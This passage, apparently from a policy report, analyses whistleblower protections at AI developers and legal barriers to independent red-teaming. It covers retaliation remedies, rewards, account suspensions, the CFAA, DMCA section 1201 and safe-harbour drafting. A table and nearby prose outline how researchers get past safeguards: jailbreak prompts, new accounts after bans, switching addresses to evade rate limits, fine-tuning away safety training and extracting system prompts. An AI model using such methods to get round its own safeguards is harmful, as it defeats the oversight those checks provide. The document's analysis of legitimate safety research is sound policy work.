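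A 90-day presumption might not settle much either. By early January, it would cover an objection made in November but not one made on 1 October. The objection would also have to qualify for protection. A dispute about sexual content does not concern a catastrophic risk, so in California she would need reasonable cause to believe that the product broke a law.

### Keeping the job while the case continues

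Retaliation cases can last for years, and an employee who eventually wins may have spent those years without pay or, if they needed a visa, outside the country. Interim orders are meant to prevent this.

SB 53 gives employees strong interim protection against retaliation. A covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order as soon as the case begins, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The court must also consider the "chilling effect" on other employees, which matters at a company where hundreds of colleagues may be watching. The order stays in force while the developer appeals. However, it does not stop the developer from dismissing the employee for unrelated conduct, so a developer could still try to use a separate accusation as grounds for dismissal.

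Illinois's Whistleblower Act also allows preliminary injunctions, but does not require judges to consider the effect on other staff. The EU directive requires member states to make interim relief available under their own laws, so the speed and strength of that relief vary by country.

Under Grassley's bill, an employee must first complain to the Department of Labor. They can take the case to a federal court, with a jury, only if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Gitau and colleagues criticise the bill for offering relief only after the employee has won. That criticism seems too harsh, because the bill also adopts the procedures of the airline statute, which let the department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, even if the employer objects. Congress could remove any doubt by writing this power explicitly into the bill.

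The procedures borrowed from the airline statute also set a short deadline. Whistleblowers must complain to the Department of Labor before they can go to court, and the airline statute gives them only 90 days to file that complaint. Gitau and colleagues describe the bill's time limit as six years from the retaliation, or longer in some cases, but the U.S. Senate text applies that limit to the court action. Unless Congress sets a longer period for the complaint, someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer could lose the claim.

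None of this helps much if an employee has to leave the United States before the department acts. Gitau and colleagues propose letting workers stay and work for up to two years once they credibly show that retaliation has put their visa status at risk. The government could renew this permission while the complaint was pending. Such a rule would create some incentive to file weak complaints, but if workers had to wait for a final judgment, the protection would come too late to help those who need it.

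### What a successful employee recovers

Reinstatement is the obvious remedy for a dismissal. Grassley's bill and the Illinois act provide for it, with the seniority the employee would have had. SB 53 does not list it, so the employee has to rely on California's other employment law. Reinstatement can also be hard to enforce fully, because a company can give a safety researcher the same title and salary but leave them out of the meetings where it decides whether to release a model.

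For employees who don't return to their jobs, money matters more. Grassley's bill would give them twice their lost pay with interest, plus compensatory damages and legal costs. Illinois provides lost pay with 9% interest, future pay, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages (a sum that requires no proof of a specific loss), and a $10,000 penalty paid to the employee. Under SB 53, employees can seek damages, and the court may order the developer to pay their legal fees, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains. The EU directive requires full compensation, calculated under national law.

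None of the American texts expressly includes equity in what a punished employee can recover. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that pay who was out of work for a year would receive about $1.1 million under a double-pay rule that counted equity. If a court counted only salary, the engineer would receive between about $480,000 and $620,000, which is close to the pay lost, so the doubling would do almost nothing to deter employers.

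Courts have not settled whether employees can recover lost equity. Gitau and colleagues think that the bill probably lets them recover vested equity, and that a court might also include unvested shares. But they note that judges have called such losses speculative, and that in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a California court held that stock options are not "wages". They propose explicitly including equity in the definition of back pay, which would cost the government nothing and remove one of the largest uncertainties that senior employees face.

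### Arbitration and waivers

Employees have less protection against retaliation if they have already signed away their right to sue. SB 53 and SB 315 forbid developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. Neither prohibits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, and federal arbitration law would probably override a state ban on them. A Californian evaluator who is dismissed after reporting to the Attorney General might therefore have their case heard in private arbitration instead of open court.

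Grassley's bill and the EU directive are clearer, because both bar any waiver of the protections by contract, including through an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute. A hearing in open court also exposes the company to publicity, which may worry it more than damages.

Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill prevents companies from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a protected report, but still lets them ask employees to sign a misleading one. They recommend a ban, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, on any agreement that a reader could reasonably think prohibits such reports.

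| | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315 and Whistleblower Act) | EU directive | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee must show | Report contributed to the harm | Employer retaliated because of the report | A report, followed by harm | Report contributed to the harm |
| Employer must show | Clearly, that it would have acted anyway | That it acted solely on other grounds | Duly justified grounds | Clearly, that it would have acted anyway |
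| Interim orders | Yes, on reasonable cause | Yes | Yes, under national law | Probably, through the Department of Labor |
| Reinstatement | Not listed | Yes | Under national law | Yes |
| Money | Damages | Lost and future pay; up to $20,000 in fixed sums | Full compensation | Double lost pay; damages |
| Legal fees | Court may award them | Yes | Under national law | Yes |
| Ban on forced arbitration | No | None in SB 315 | Yes | Yes |

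A legislature could combine the best of these: the EU's presumption of retaliation, California's interim orders, and the federal bill's reinstatement, double pay and ban on forced arbitration, with equity expressly included. Employers would object that the presumption lets a failing employee gain protection by filing a report just before being dismissed. A company that had recorded the poor performance before the report should still be able to rebut the presumption.

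### Evidence from 30 cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how often retaliation happens and what motivates people to report. The researchers drew a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields of data.

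Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because the sources were unclear in some cases. Employers wrongly dismissed 20% to 30% of them, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. It had a positive effect for 17% to 30%.

Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 13 of the 30 cases (43%). The evidence was unclear in another 12, so the true share could be as high as 83%. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and better remedies for dismissal would not address that doubt.

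Money was a motive in 27% of the cases, and moral concerns in at least 87%. But Beri and Baker found that only four of the 30 cases involved a legal process that could have paid the whistleblower a reward, so the 27% figure is weak evidence of how people would behave if rewards were widely available.

The sample has serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It includes only people who reported successfully. Those who stayed silent may well have been more afraid, in which case the study understates the deterrent effect. The sample also favours famous cases. Retaliation makes a better news story, so the share of whistleblowers who suffer it may be lower in general than the study suggests. With only 30 cases, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The study is good evidence that retaliation against prominent whistleblowers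 is common, but it cannot predict how often an AI developer would retaliate.

### How small the fines are

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. The maximum is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.5% of the roughly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI.

SB 53's much larger penalty, up to $1 million per violation, covers failures such as publishing false statements, not reporting an incident, or breaking the company's own safety framework, but not retaliation. A developer could therefore be fined 100 times as much for concealing an incident as for firing the employee who revealed it.

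Gitau and colleagues propose a federal penalty for retaliation of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or at most $5 million for a company at the threshold and $50 million for one with revenue of $5 billion. They also propose criminal penalties for managers who knowingly retaliate. Illinois already treats a violation of its Whistleblower Act as a misdemeanour. Personal liability could deter managers who would not be deterred by a fine on the company, but prosecutors would have to prove motive beyond reasonable doubt, so convictions would probably be rare.

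Private damages do more than the existing fines because they grow with the employee's loss. If a court ordered a developer to repay $2 million in confiscated equity, the award would be 200 times the maximum Californian fine but only 0.4% of the revenue of a company at the threshold. Damages therefore compensate employees much better than they deter large companies, unless the case also brings embarrassing evidence into open court.

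### Whether rewards could make up the loss

Some laws offer people money for information. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects because of their tip. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what they recover, typically 15% to 25% when the government joins the case. None of the four laws and proposals compared above offers a reward.

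The best-known evidence that rewards work comes from health care. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either the SEC or auditors did. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can therefore often seek rewards under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Supporters of rewards would predict a large gap like this, but rewards may not explain all of it, because health care differs from other industries in other ways and false billing may be unusually easy for staff to recognise.

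Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of experiments by Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. They also cite the SEC's whistleblower programme, which recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That total shows that paid tips can lead to large cases, but not how many of the whistleblowers would have come forward without payment.

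If the SEC's percentages were applied to AI law, a whistleblower's award would depend heavily on the size of the penalty. The European rows are hypothetical because EU law does not offer whistleblowers a share of AI Act fines.

| Maximum penalty | 10% reward | 30% reward |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation: $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
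| EU, company with turnover of €500 million: €15 million (hypothetical reward) | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| EU, company with turnover of €5 billion: €150 million (hypothetical reward) | €15 million | €45 million |

In California, the reward would replace between 5% and 15% of a $2 million loss if the Attorney General won the case and obtained the maximum penalty. An employee who thought there was a one-in-four chance of that would value the reward at between $25,000 and $75,000, payable perhaps years later. Several violations could raise the total, but a $2 million reward would require penalties totalling $6.7 million at the 30% rate, or $20 million at the 10% rate. A single Californian penalty would be too small to qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million.

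Increasing the percentage cannot solve this, because even the entire penalty would cover only half the loss. Beri and Baker also explain that a reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, report it, and split the profit. A state that wants rewards to matter therefore needs either much larger penalties or another source of money for the rewards.

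Rewards based on penalties also pay nothing to an evaluator who warns about a danger that breaks no law, however valuable the warning, because there is no penalty to share. That evaluator can still recover private damages for retaliation if the law protects the report. But damages pay nothing to someone who resigns before the company has done anything unlawful, or who never gets another interview and cannot prove why. A publicly funded grant for legal advice and living costs might help these people more than a small chance of a large reward.

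### Objections to paying for reports

The most common objection is that rewards attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to only 47 people. Beri and Baker answer that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely lead to penalties. Companies would gain less from obeying the law if innocent ones were often fined.

That reply is convincing about compliance but gives too little weight to the effort of reading the tips. Beri and Baker themselves cite criticism that the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people is badly understaffed, with at least 500 tips per person each year. An AI office would receive tips from a much smaller industry, but it would need people who could tell a real model failure from a misunderstood test result, and those people are scarce.

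Rewards could also encourage delay, since a longer violation may lead to a larger penalty. Delay is more worrying in AI than in accounting because a dangerous model may remain in use while an employee waits. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but few of them had a reward to wait for. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and only original information qualifies, so someone who waits may lose the reward to a colleague. An AI programme could adopt both rules and pay a higher percentage for warnings that arrive before any harm.

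Large rewards could also weaken trust within safety teams. If a colleague could earn millions by reporting a violation, people might stop asking for help with an ambiguous test, which adds to the worry that reports discourage candid debate. There is no direct evidence on how AI teams would react. Wallmeier's review found conflicting results on a related question, whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting. In a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, all of whom could have received a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act, gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People have good reason to describe themselves this way, so the finding is only mildly reassuring.

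Restricting rewards to proven violations would limit the damage, since nobody could profit from a colleague's speculation alone. Beri and Baker also suggest that some people, such as auditors, might not need the same rewards because they already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing. This exception would need careful drafting for AI developers, because safety evaluators are also paid to find problems. Excluding them would deny rewards to the employees SB 53 treats as best placed to report a catastrophic risk.

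## Finding what stops independent researchers from testing models

If a university researcher tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, the developer can close the account or threaten to sue. Remedies for workplace retaliation do not help the researcher, because the developer is not their employer. Companies keep both powers in their terms of service because they need them against people who misuse their models, but a test for harmful behaviour can look exactly like misuse.

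To learn whether a model will help somebody write malware, a researcher has to ask it for malware. If the model refuses, the researcher tries again with a jailbreak, perhaps by hiding the request inside a role-play, because a real attacker would do the same. A thorough study may repeat this many times with automated tools. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study that tried jailbreaks in 13 "forbidden scenarios", including fraud, hate speech and physical harm. The researchers had taken the scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, so anyone reading the logs would have seen a customer repeatedly breaking the rules.

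Developers also have tighter control over who studies their products than earlier internet companies did. People can test a search engine without logging in, and many posts on social networks are public. The leading AI models mostly require an account, and only the user sees the answers.

### What happens to researchers' accounts

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, gave the first broad diagnosis of what stops independent researchers from testing models. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot tell how many accounts the companies suspended or what the researchers had done.

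The best-documented case involves the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors. He and the scientist Gary Marcus were investigating what they called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney banned Southen after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney closed those too and kept the subscription fees.

Midjourney also rewrote its terms to warn users who knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues describe the change as a penalty for this kind of research. The wording does not mention research, but a researcher who tests the model by making it reproduce a protected image could easily feel threatened by it.

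Researchers studying jailbreaks on popular chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because it was designed for Chinese and partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. They ran a smaller test on it instead. They did not report any trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

A researcher who loses an account can lose more than the project that caused the suspension, because other work often depends on the same access. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers therefore wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Others choose milder tests, such as prompts that produce offensive text rather than offensive images. Researchers who find a serious flaw may be unsure whether they can publish it, and may share it only with close contacts or withhold it for longer than necessary, which keeps it from the public and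 perhaps even the developer.

Fear of suspension also affects which models people study. Most of the independent testing known to the paper's authors used either Meta's Llama 2 or OpenAI's models. Researchers could download Llama 2 and run it on their own computers, so Meta had no account to close. OpenAI's models were powerful, widely used and easy to access through software, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. A shortage of published flaws in another company's model may therefore mean only that few outsiders risked testing it.

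### Seven companies' policies compared

The 23 authors of the paper read the public policies of seven companies and rated them on several criteria. They asked whether a company promised legal protection for good-faith testing, whether it explained how it detected and punished violations, whether it gave users reasons, and whether a suspended user could appeal. All seven had usage policies that prohibited much of what a tester would need to do. The ratings describe early 2024:

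| Company | Protection for good-faith testing | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic safety research, with unclear limits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at the company's discretion | No | No | No |
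| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permits stress tests if the tester reports harmful results; no legal promise | No | No | No |

Anthropic and Meta each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise on those terms gives little protection to someone whose findings embarrass the company, since the company decides afterwards whether it applied.

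OpenAI extended its protection to academic safety research in January 2024, after seeing a draft of the paper. Its entry would have looked worse before then. The change suggests that at least some of these restrictions remained because nobody had pressed the companies to reconsider them.

In March 2024, eight of the authors announced an open letter in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, asking AI companies to protect good-faith research from both lawsuits and account suspensions. The letter shows that many people in the field wanted this protection, but not whether any of them had ever abandoned a test.

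Eleven months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the same authors, repeated that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. The companies' policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to look for threats to American national security. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The brief calls their progress on that promise uneven, because some paid for reports of security flaws but few gave concrete protection to safety research.

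Neither the paper nor the brief covers the terms in force in 2026, and both rest on the same survey. The table therefore records the original problem but is not good evidence that any of these companies still has the same policy. OpenAI and Midjourney each changed their terms within a few months while the authors were working. A researcher planning a test now should check the current terms for any ban on bypassing safeguards, and for an exception that names safety research as well as security research. If there is an exception, it matters just as much who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and whether the exception protects the researcher from losing the account as well as from lawsuits.

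### Contract and computer-misuse law

The simplest claim a company could bring is for breach of contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts the terms, and a jailbreak will often break them. American courts normally award damages only for the loss a breach caused, and a few thousand prompts that the researcher has paid for cause very little. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and a university may not want to approve a project that deliberately breaks a contract.

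The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, is more frightening because it carries criminal penalties and also allows private lawsuits. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding access, a jailbreak could be a federal crime.

The Supreme Court made that reading much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. The offence covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to reach. The Court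 left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed.

A researcher who types forbidden questions into the company's own interface is in much the same position as the sergeant. Two kinds of testing look riskier. If a prompt makes a chatbot reveal another customer's files, the researcher has reached information that was off limits. And after a ban, the company can argue that it has withdrawn permission, so opening a new account is access without authorisation. The answer depends on the test, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is complicated for prompt-based attacks.

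Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. The policy applies to someone who accesses a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to promote security or safety. It guides only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and state prosecutors can still bring charges under their own states' computer-crime laws.

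It also does not clearly cover AI testing unrelated to security. In *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (April 2024), the security company HackerOne asked the department to fill this gap. That same month, the department's own computer-crime section wrote to the Copyright Office that research into bias and other harmful outputs could be as critical for AI as security research has been for computer networks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, the department later announced that it was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws. Researchers cannot rely on such an announcement in court.

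### What the Copyright Office decided in 2024

Copyright law is relevant because AI systems are made of software. Congress added Section 1201 to the copyright act in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to the Library of Congress, the section generally forbids people to circumvent technology that effectively restricts access to a copyrighted work. Its usual targets are people who break the encryption on films or games. A company might argue that a safety filter is such a technology and that a jailbreak circumvents it. Copyright owners can sue over violations, and wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

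Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council (an industry group), HackerOne and a group of academics, some of whom had co-written the safe harbour paper, supported the request and broadened it to "AI trustworthiness research", which also covered discrimination, infringement and harmful outputs.

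The recorded opponents of the proposed exemption were groups representing the film, music, game, news publishing, disc encryption and app industries, and none was a frontier developer. They worried mainly that a broad exemption would weaken the protection on products such as DVDs.

The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. Her reasons were better for researchers than the result. She thought the research valuable and probably not an infringement of copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was not what stood in its way, because it probably did not apply to the methods researchers had described:

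| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why this is probably not illegal circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban, or borrow a colleague's | They log in with valid details and leave the login system intact |
| Rate limit | Add delays between requests, or change internet addresses | The limit asks users to hold back; it does not require a key or code to get in |
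| Safety filters and training | Write jailbreak prompts | Countless other prompts get through, and the system processes a jailbreak like any of them |
| Safety training | Fine-tune the model on new data | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken the training by accident, so it hardly controls access |

Hacking the login system itself, by contrast, might well violate section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office also said that its view of new accounts "is not an approval of this conduct". A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may be safe under copyright law but still be breaking a contract and running the risk under the CFAA described above.

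The Register partly disagreed with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that she has to consult and that supported the exemption. NTIA (2024) agreed with her about accounts and rate limits, but thought that a jailbreak could count as circumvention if it made a model disclose its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company adds to each conversation. She thought even this was unlikely to count. A judge could side with either, since the Register based her view on a thin factual record and her recommendation does not bind the courts.

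So researchers got an official opinion but no exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose account comes from people involved in the campaign, welcomes the opinion because anyone a company threatens under section 1201 over a jailbreak can now cite it. The Center also warns that breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal.

Another of the Register's reasons for refusal was that if the government exempts conduct that was never illegal, people may conclude that similar conduct outside the exemption is illegal. Supporters of exemptions tend to overlook this argument. It is persuasive for ordinary prompting, where her reading of the law is strong, but much less so for the system-prompt case, on which two government bodies disagreed.

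The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due by 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office grouped them into ten classes. Its overview names only one class, on repairing computer programs, so it is unclear from the overview whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. Any new exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review, so the current exemption for security research should continue.

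### Why protection for security research is not enough

Security researchers have spent years winning the protections they now have: an exemption from section 1201, the Justice Department's charging policy, and promises from many companies. AI testers cannot simply use them, because all three depend on the idea of a security flaw, which usually means a weakness that lets someone get into a system or take something from it.

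Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men, conceals its own mistakes from users, or recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. These results are harmful, but they involve no break-in or data leak, and the system is working as its developer built it. The Justice Department's definition mentions "safety" only as a purpose for which the researcher uses the results. The research must still investigate a security flaw or vulnerability.

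NTIA suggested that a biased or discriminatory output might count as a security flaw, because correcting it would make the system safer, and asked the Register to read the existing security exemption that way. She declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. She also pointed out that the broader reading would not help much. The exemption covers testing on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on a system whose owner has agreed. Most AI testing takes place on the developer's servers, and the researchers who need protection are those without the developer's agreement.

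Company promises had the same limits in 2024. Those from Anthropic and Meta covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts, but not jailbreaking a model to see whether it would produce hate speech or misinformation.

In practice, the boundary between security research and breaking the rules is arbitrary. The U.S. Copyright Office noticed that researchers used much the same techniques whatever kind of harm they were looking for. The same role-play prompt might count as security research if it extracts a password and as a breach of the rules if it extracts a racist joke. A researcher often cannot know in advance which a test will produce.

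The gap matters most when a test for a harm unrelated to security requires a jailbreak, an automated attack or deliberately offensive requests. Someone who asks a chatbot 500 ordinary questions about salaries and compares the answers for men and women has probably broken no rule and needs no special protection, unless the company restricts automated use. Some tests, such as making an image generator produce sexual images of children, can be crimes whatever the researcher's purpose, and only a government can promise not to prosecute.

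### Documented reprisals and feared ones

The evidence of account suspensions is thin. It consists of Southen's experience with Midjourney, the jailbreak study that had to work around Baidu, and suspensions at four companies, which Longpre and colleagues report mostly without details. These cases show that the risk is real, but not how common it is. It is unclear in every case whether the company knew it was dealing with research or an automated system had flagged the account.

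Neither the safe harbour paper nor the Copyright Office's review identifies a case in which an AI developer sued an independent researcher for testing a model. The nearest example is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. Although OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent, a graduate student could reasonably be alarmed that a leading developer was willing to describe adversarial prompting as hacking in a court filing.

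Longpre and colleagues say the legal risks "are not theoretical", but most of their support comes from related fields. Companies have used the CFAA against security researchers. The paper also cites a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk might sue. This is good evidence that fear of a lawsuit can end research, but weaker evidence about AI, where the threats have been vaguer.

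The central dispute in the copyright proceeding was whether fear had prevented AI research. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) relied on the open letter and argued that the Copyright Office had never required proof of lawsuits or threatening letters. NTIA accepted that the researchers' statements showed a real deterrent. The Register agreed that researchers did not need to show specific threats, but she found no example of a project dropped because of section 1201. She also listed several published studies in which researchers had attacked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard with no apparent consequences.

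She had to decide only whether one section of copyright law was deterring researchers, and she was probably right that it was not the main cause. She accepted that account requirements and rate limits had hindered some research, but concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own systems. A copyright exemption would not have restored Southen's account, for example. Her conclusion supports the most important point in the safe harbour paper's diagnosis.

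The published studies are also less reassuring than they look, because abandoned projects produce no papers. The safe harbour paper has the same weakness. Its account of deterrence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, nearly all of whom had gone ahead with their research. As the authors acknowledge, this leaves out people who were too worried to start. The evidence also comes from people who were campaigning for a safe harbour and had reason to emphasise the obstacles.

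There is therefore good evidence that suspensions happen and change what some researchers do, moderate evidence that fear of legal action adds to the effect, and poor evidence on how much testing is missing as a result. Better figures would not be hard to collect. Someone could survey AI researchers who have never tested a closed model about why they haven't, and companies could publish how many suspended users said they were doing research and how many of those got their accounts back.

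## Writing a safe harbour for independent researchers

After diagnosing the problem, Longpre and colleagues drafted two short promises that a company could copy into its policies, one about lawsuits and one about accounts, and listed the duties researchers would accept in return. Their draft is a useful starting point because they took a position on nearly every choice a drafter faces.

### Why a promise not to sue is not enough

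Under the legal promise, the company would not sue or threaten anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It would make no claim under section 1201 of the copyright act and would waive any term of service that forbids the research. It would also treat the testing as authorised under the CFAA, the federal hacking law. That last commitment probably matters most, since a company that has publicly authorised a test will struggle to argue that the tester gained access without permission. Because none of these commitments bind prosecutors, Longpre and colleagues want governments to give their own guidance on tests that might produce illegal content.

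The technical promise covers researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends, and restore the account if the research turns out to have been in good faith. It would also agree not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests.

A company's lawyers will find the legal promise easier to accept, since it doesn't change the daily running of the service. But Midjourney closed Reid Southen's accounts without suing him, so a promise not to sue would have left him locked out. Opening another account would have added to his legal risk, and doing so is difficult because companies may also block a researcher's credit card and email address. With only a technical promise, a researcher would have a working account but might still drop a paper after a letter from the company's lawyers.

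### Who qualifies

A safe harbour can protect certain people or certain conduct. OpenAI's 2024 promise took the first approach in part, by naming academic safety research. Universities are easy to verify, and most have ethics boards. But a rule limited to academics would protect careless researchers at universities and exclude Southen, who is an artist, along with most journalists and patient groups.

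Longpre and colleagues prefer to base protection on conduct, an idea they take from an earlier proposal for research on social media. Anyone who follows the rules is protected, but they lose that protection if they cannot later show that they followed them. This is clearly the better rule for lawsuits, because a court can examine what the person did. It works less well for accounts, because an automated filter that detects 400 requests for malware has little information beyond the requests themselves.

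Asking researchers to identify themselves helps a developer tell declared testers from unknown attackers, and it doesn't require the developer to choose who may take part. Anthropic already requires people who look for security flaws in its systems to register with a HackerOne email address and to attach their HackerOne username to every request. It could offer the same arrangement to people who test its models.

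### Which systems and tests to include

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers technical faults in the company's websites and applications. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with what the models write. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but a researcher who sends one has no protection for the testing that produced it.

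In March, OpenAI (2026) went further and opened a public bounty programme for safety problems that are not security flaws. It covers, for example, text that an attacker plants to hijack a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain outside the programme. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the researcher can identify discrete steps to fix them.

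Programmes like these set out which findings a company will pay for. A company has good reason not to pay for every rude answer a tester elicits, but it should still protect the tester. A drafter should list the tests that are safe to run separately from those that earn a reward, and make the list of safe tests much longer. In the draft by Longpre and colleagues, that list includes tests for any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids.

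A company can authorise testing only on its own systems, so a researcher studying a health app built on another developer's model needs a promise from both the app's maker and the model's developer.

### What the researcher must do

The duties in the draft come from software security. Researchers must stay within the listed systems, avoid disrupting the service or harming users, and report flaws promptly. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

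Some rules from software security fit AI models badly. Anthropic asks testers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists, and not to use tools that generate substantial traffic. That makes sense for a broken login page, where a single successful entry proves the flaw exists. But for many model flaws, researchers need to measure how often they occur. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3 of 100 test conversations, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the true rate might be close to zero. With the same 3% rate in 2,000 conversations, the margin falls below one point. A safe harbour for model research should allow as many queries as researchers need to answer their question, perhaps at an agreed speed.

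A safe harbour needs a fixed period after which researchers may publish. Anthropic's security policy asks researchers to tell nobody else about a flaw until the company gives written notice, but sets no deadline for giving it. The company says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but a slow reply could still hold up a paper indefinitely. With a fixed period, the consequences of delay fall on the company, which is the only party able to repair the model.

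### Who decides whether the research was in good faith

In the May 2026 version of its public bug bounty, Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, two years after the safe harbour paper criticised that wording. It generally presumes good faith if the researcher follows the policy, so most disputes may never depend on that discretion.

HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for many companies, says the company and the researcher should try to agree, and otherwise look to best practices in the field, rather than let one side decide. This removes the company's veto but doesn't specify who decides if they still disagree. For suspended accounts, Longpre and colleagues suggest independent review, perhaps with help from partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that gives researchers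 computing power and AI tools.

A workable clause would name an outside reviewer and set a deadline in days. Once the researcher showed they had followed the published rules, the company would have to prove bad faith. The company could keep the researcher's account closed while the reviewer decided, which is relevant to the objection about misuse discussed below.

The clause should also state which version of the policy applies. Anthropic applies the old version to flaws that a researcher disclosed before a change, so someone who tested in April and reported in June would seem to fall under a policy rewritten in May. HackerOne avoids this problem by stating that protection should apply to the research itself, whether or not the researcher had accepted any terms, and that the company may not remove it retroactively.

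### Four sources of protection

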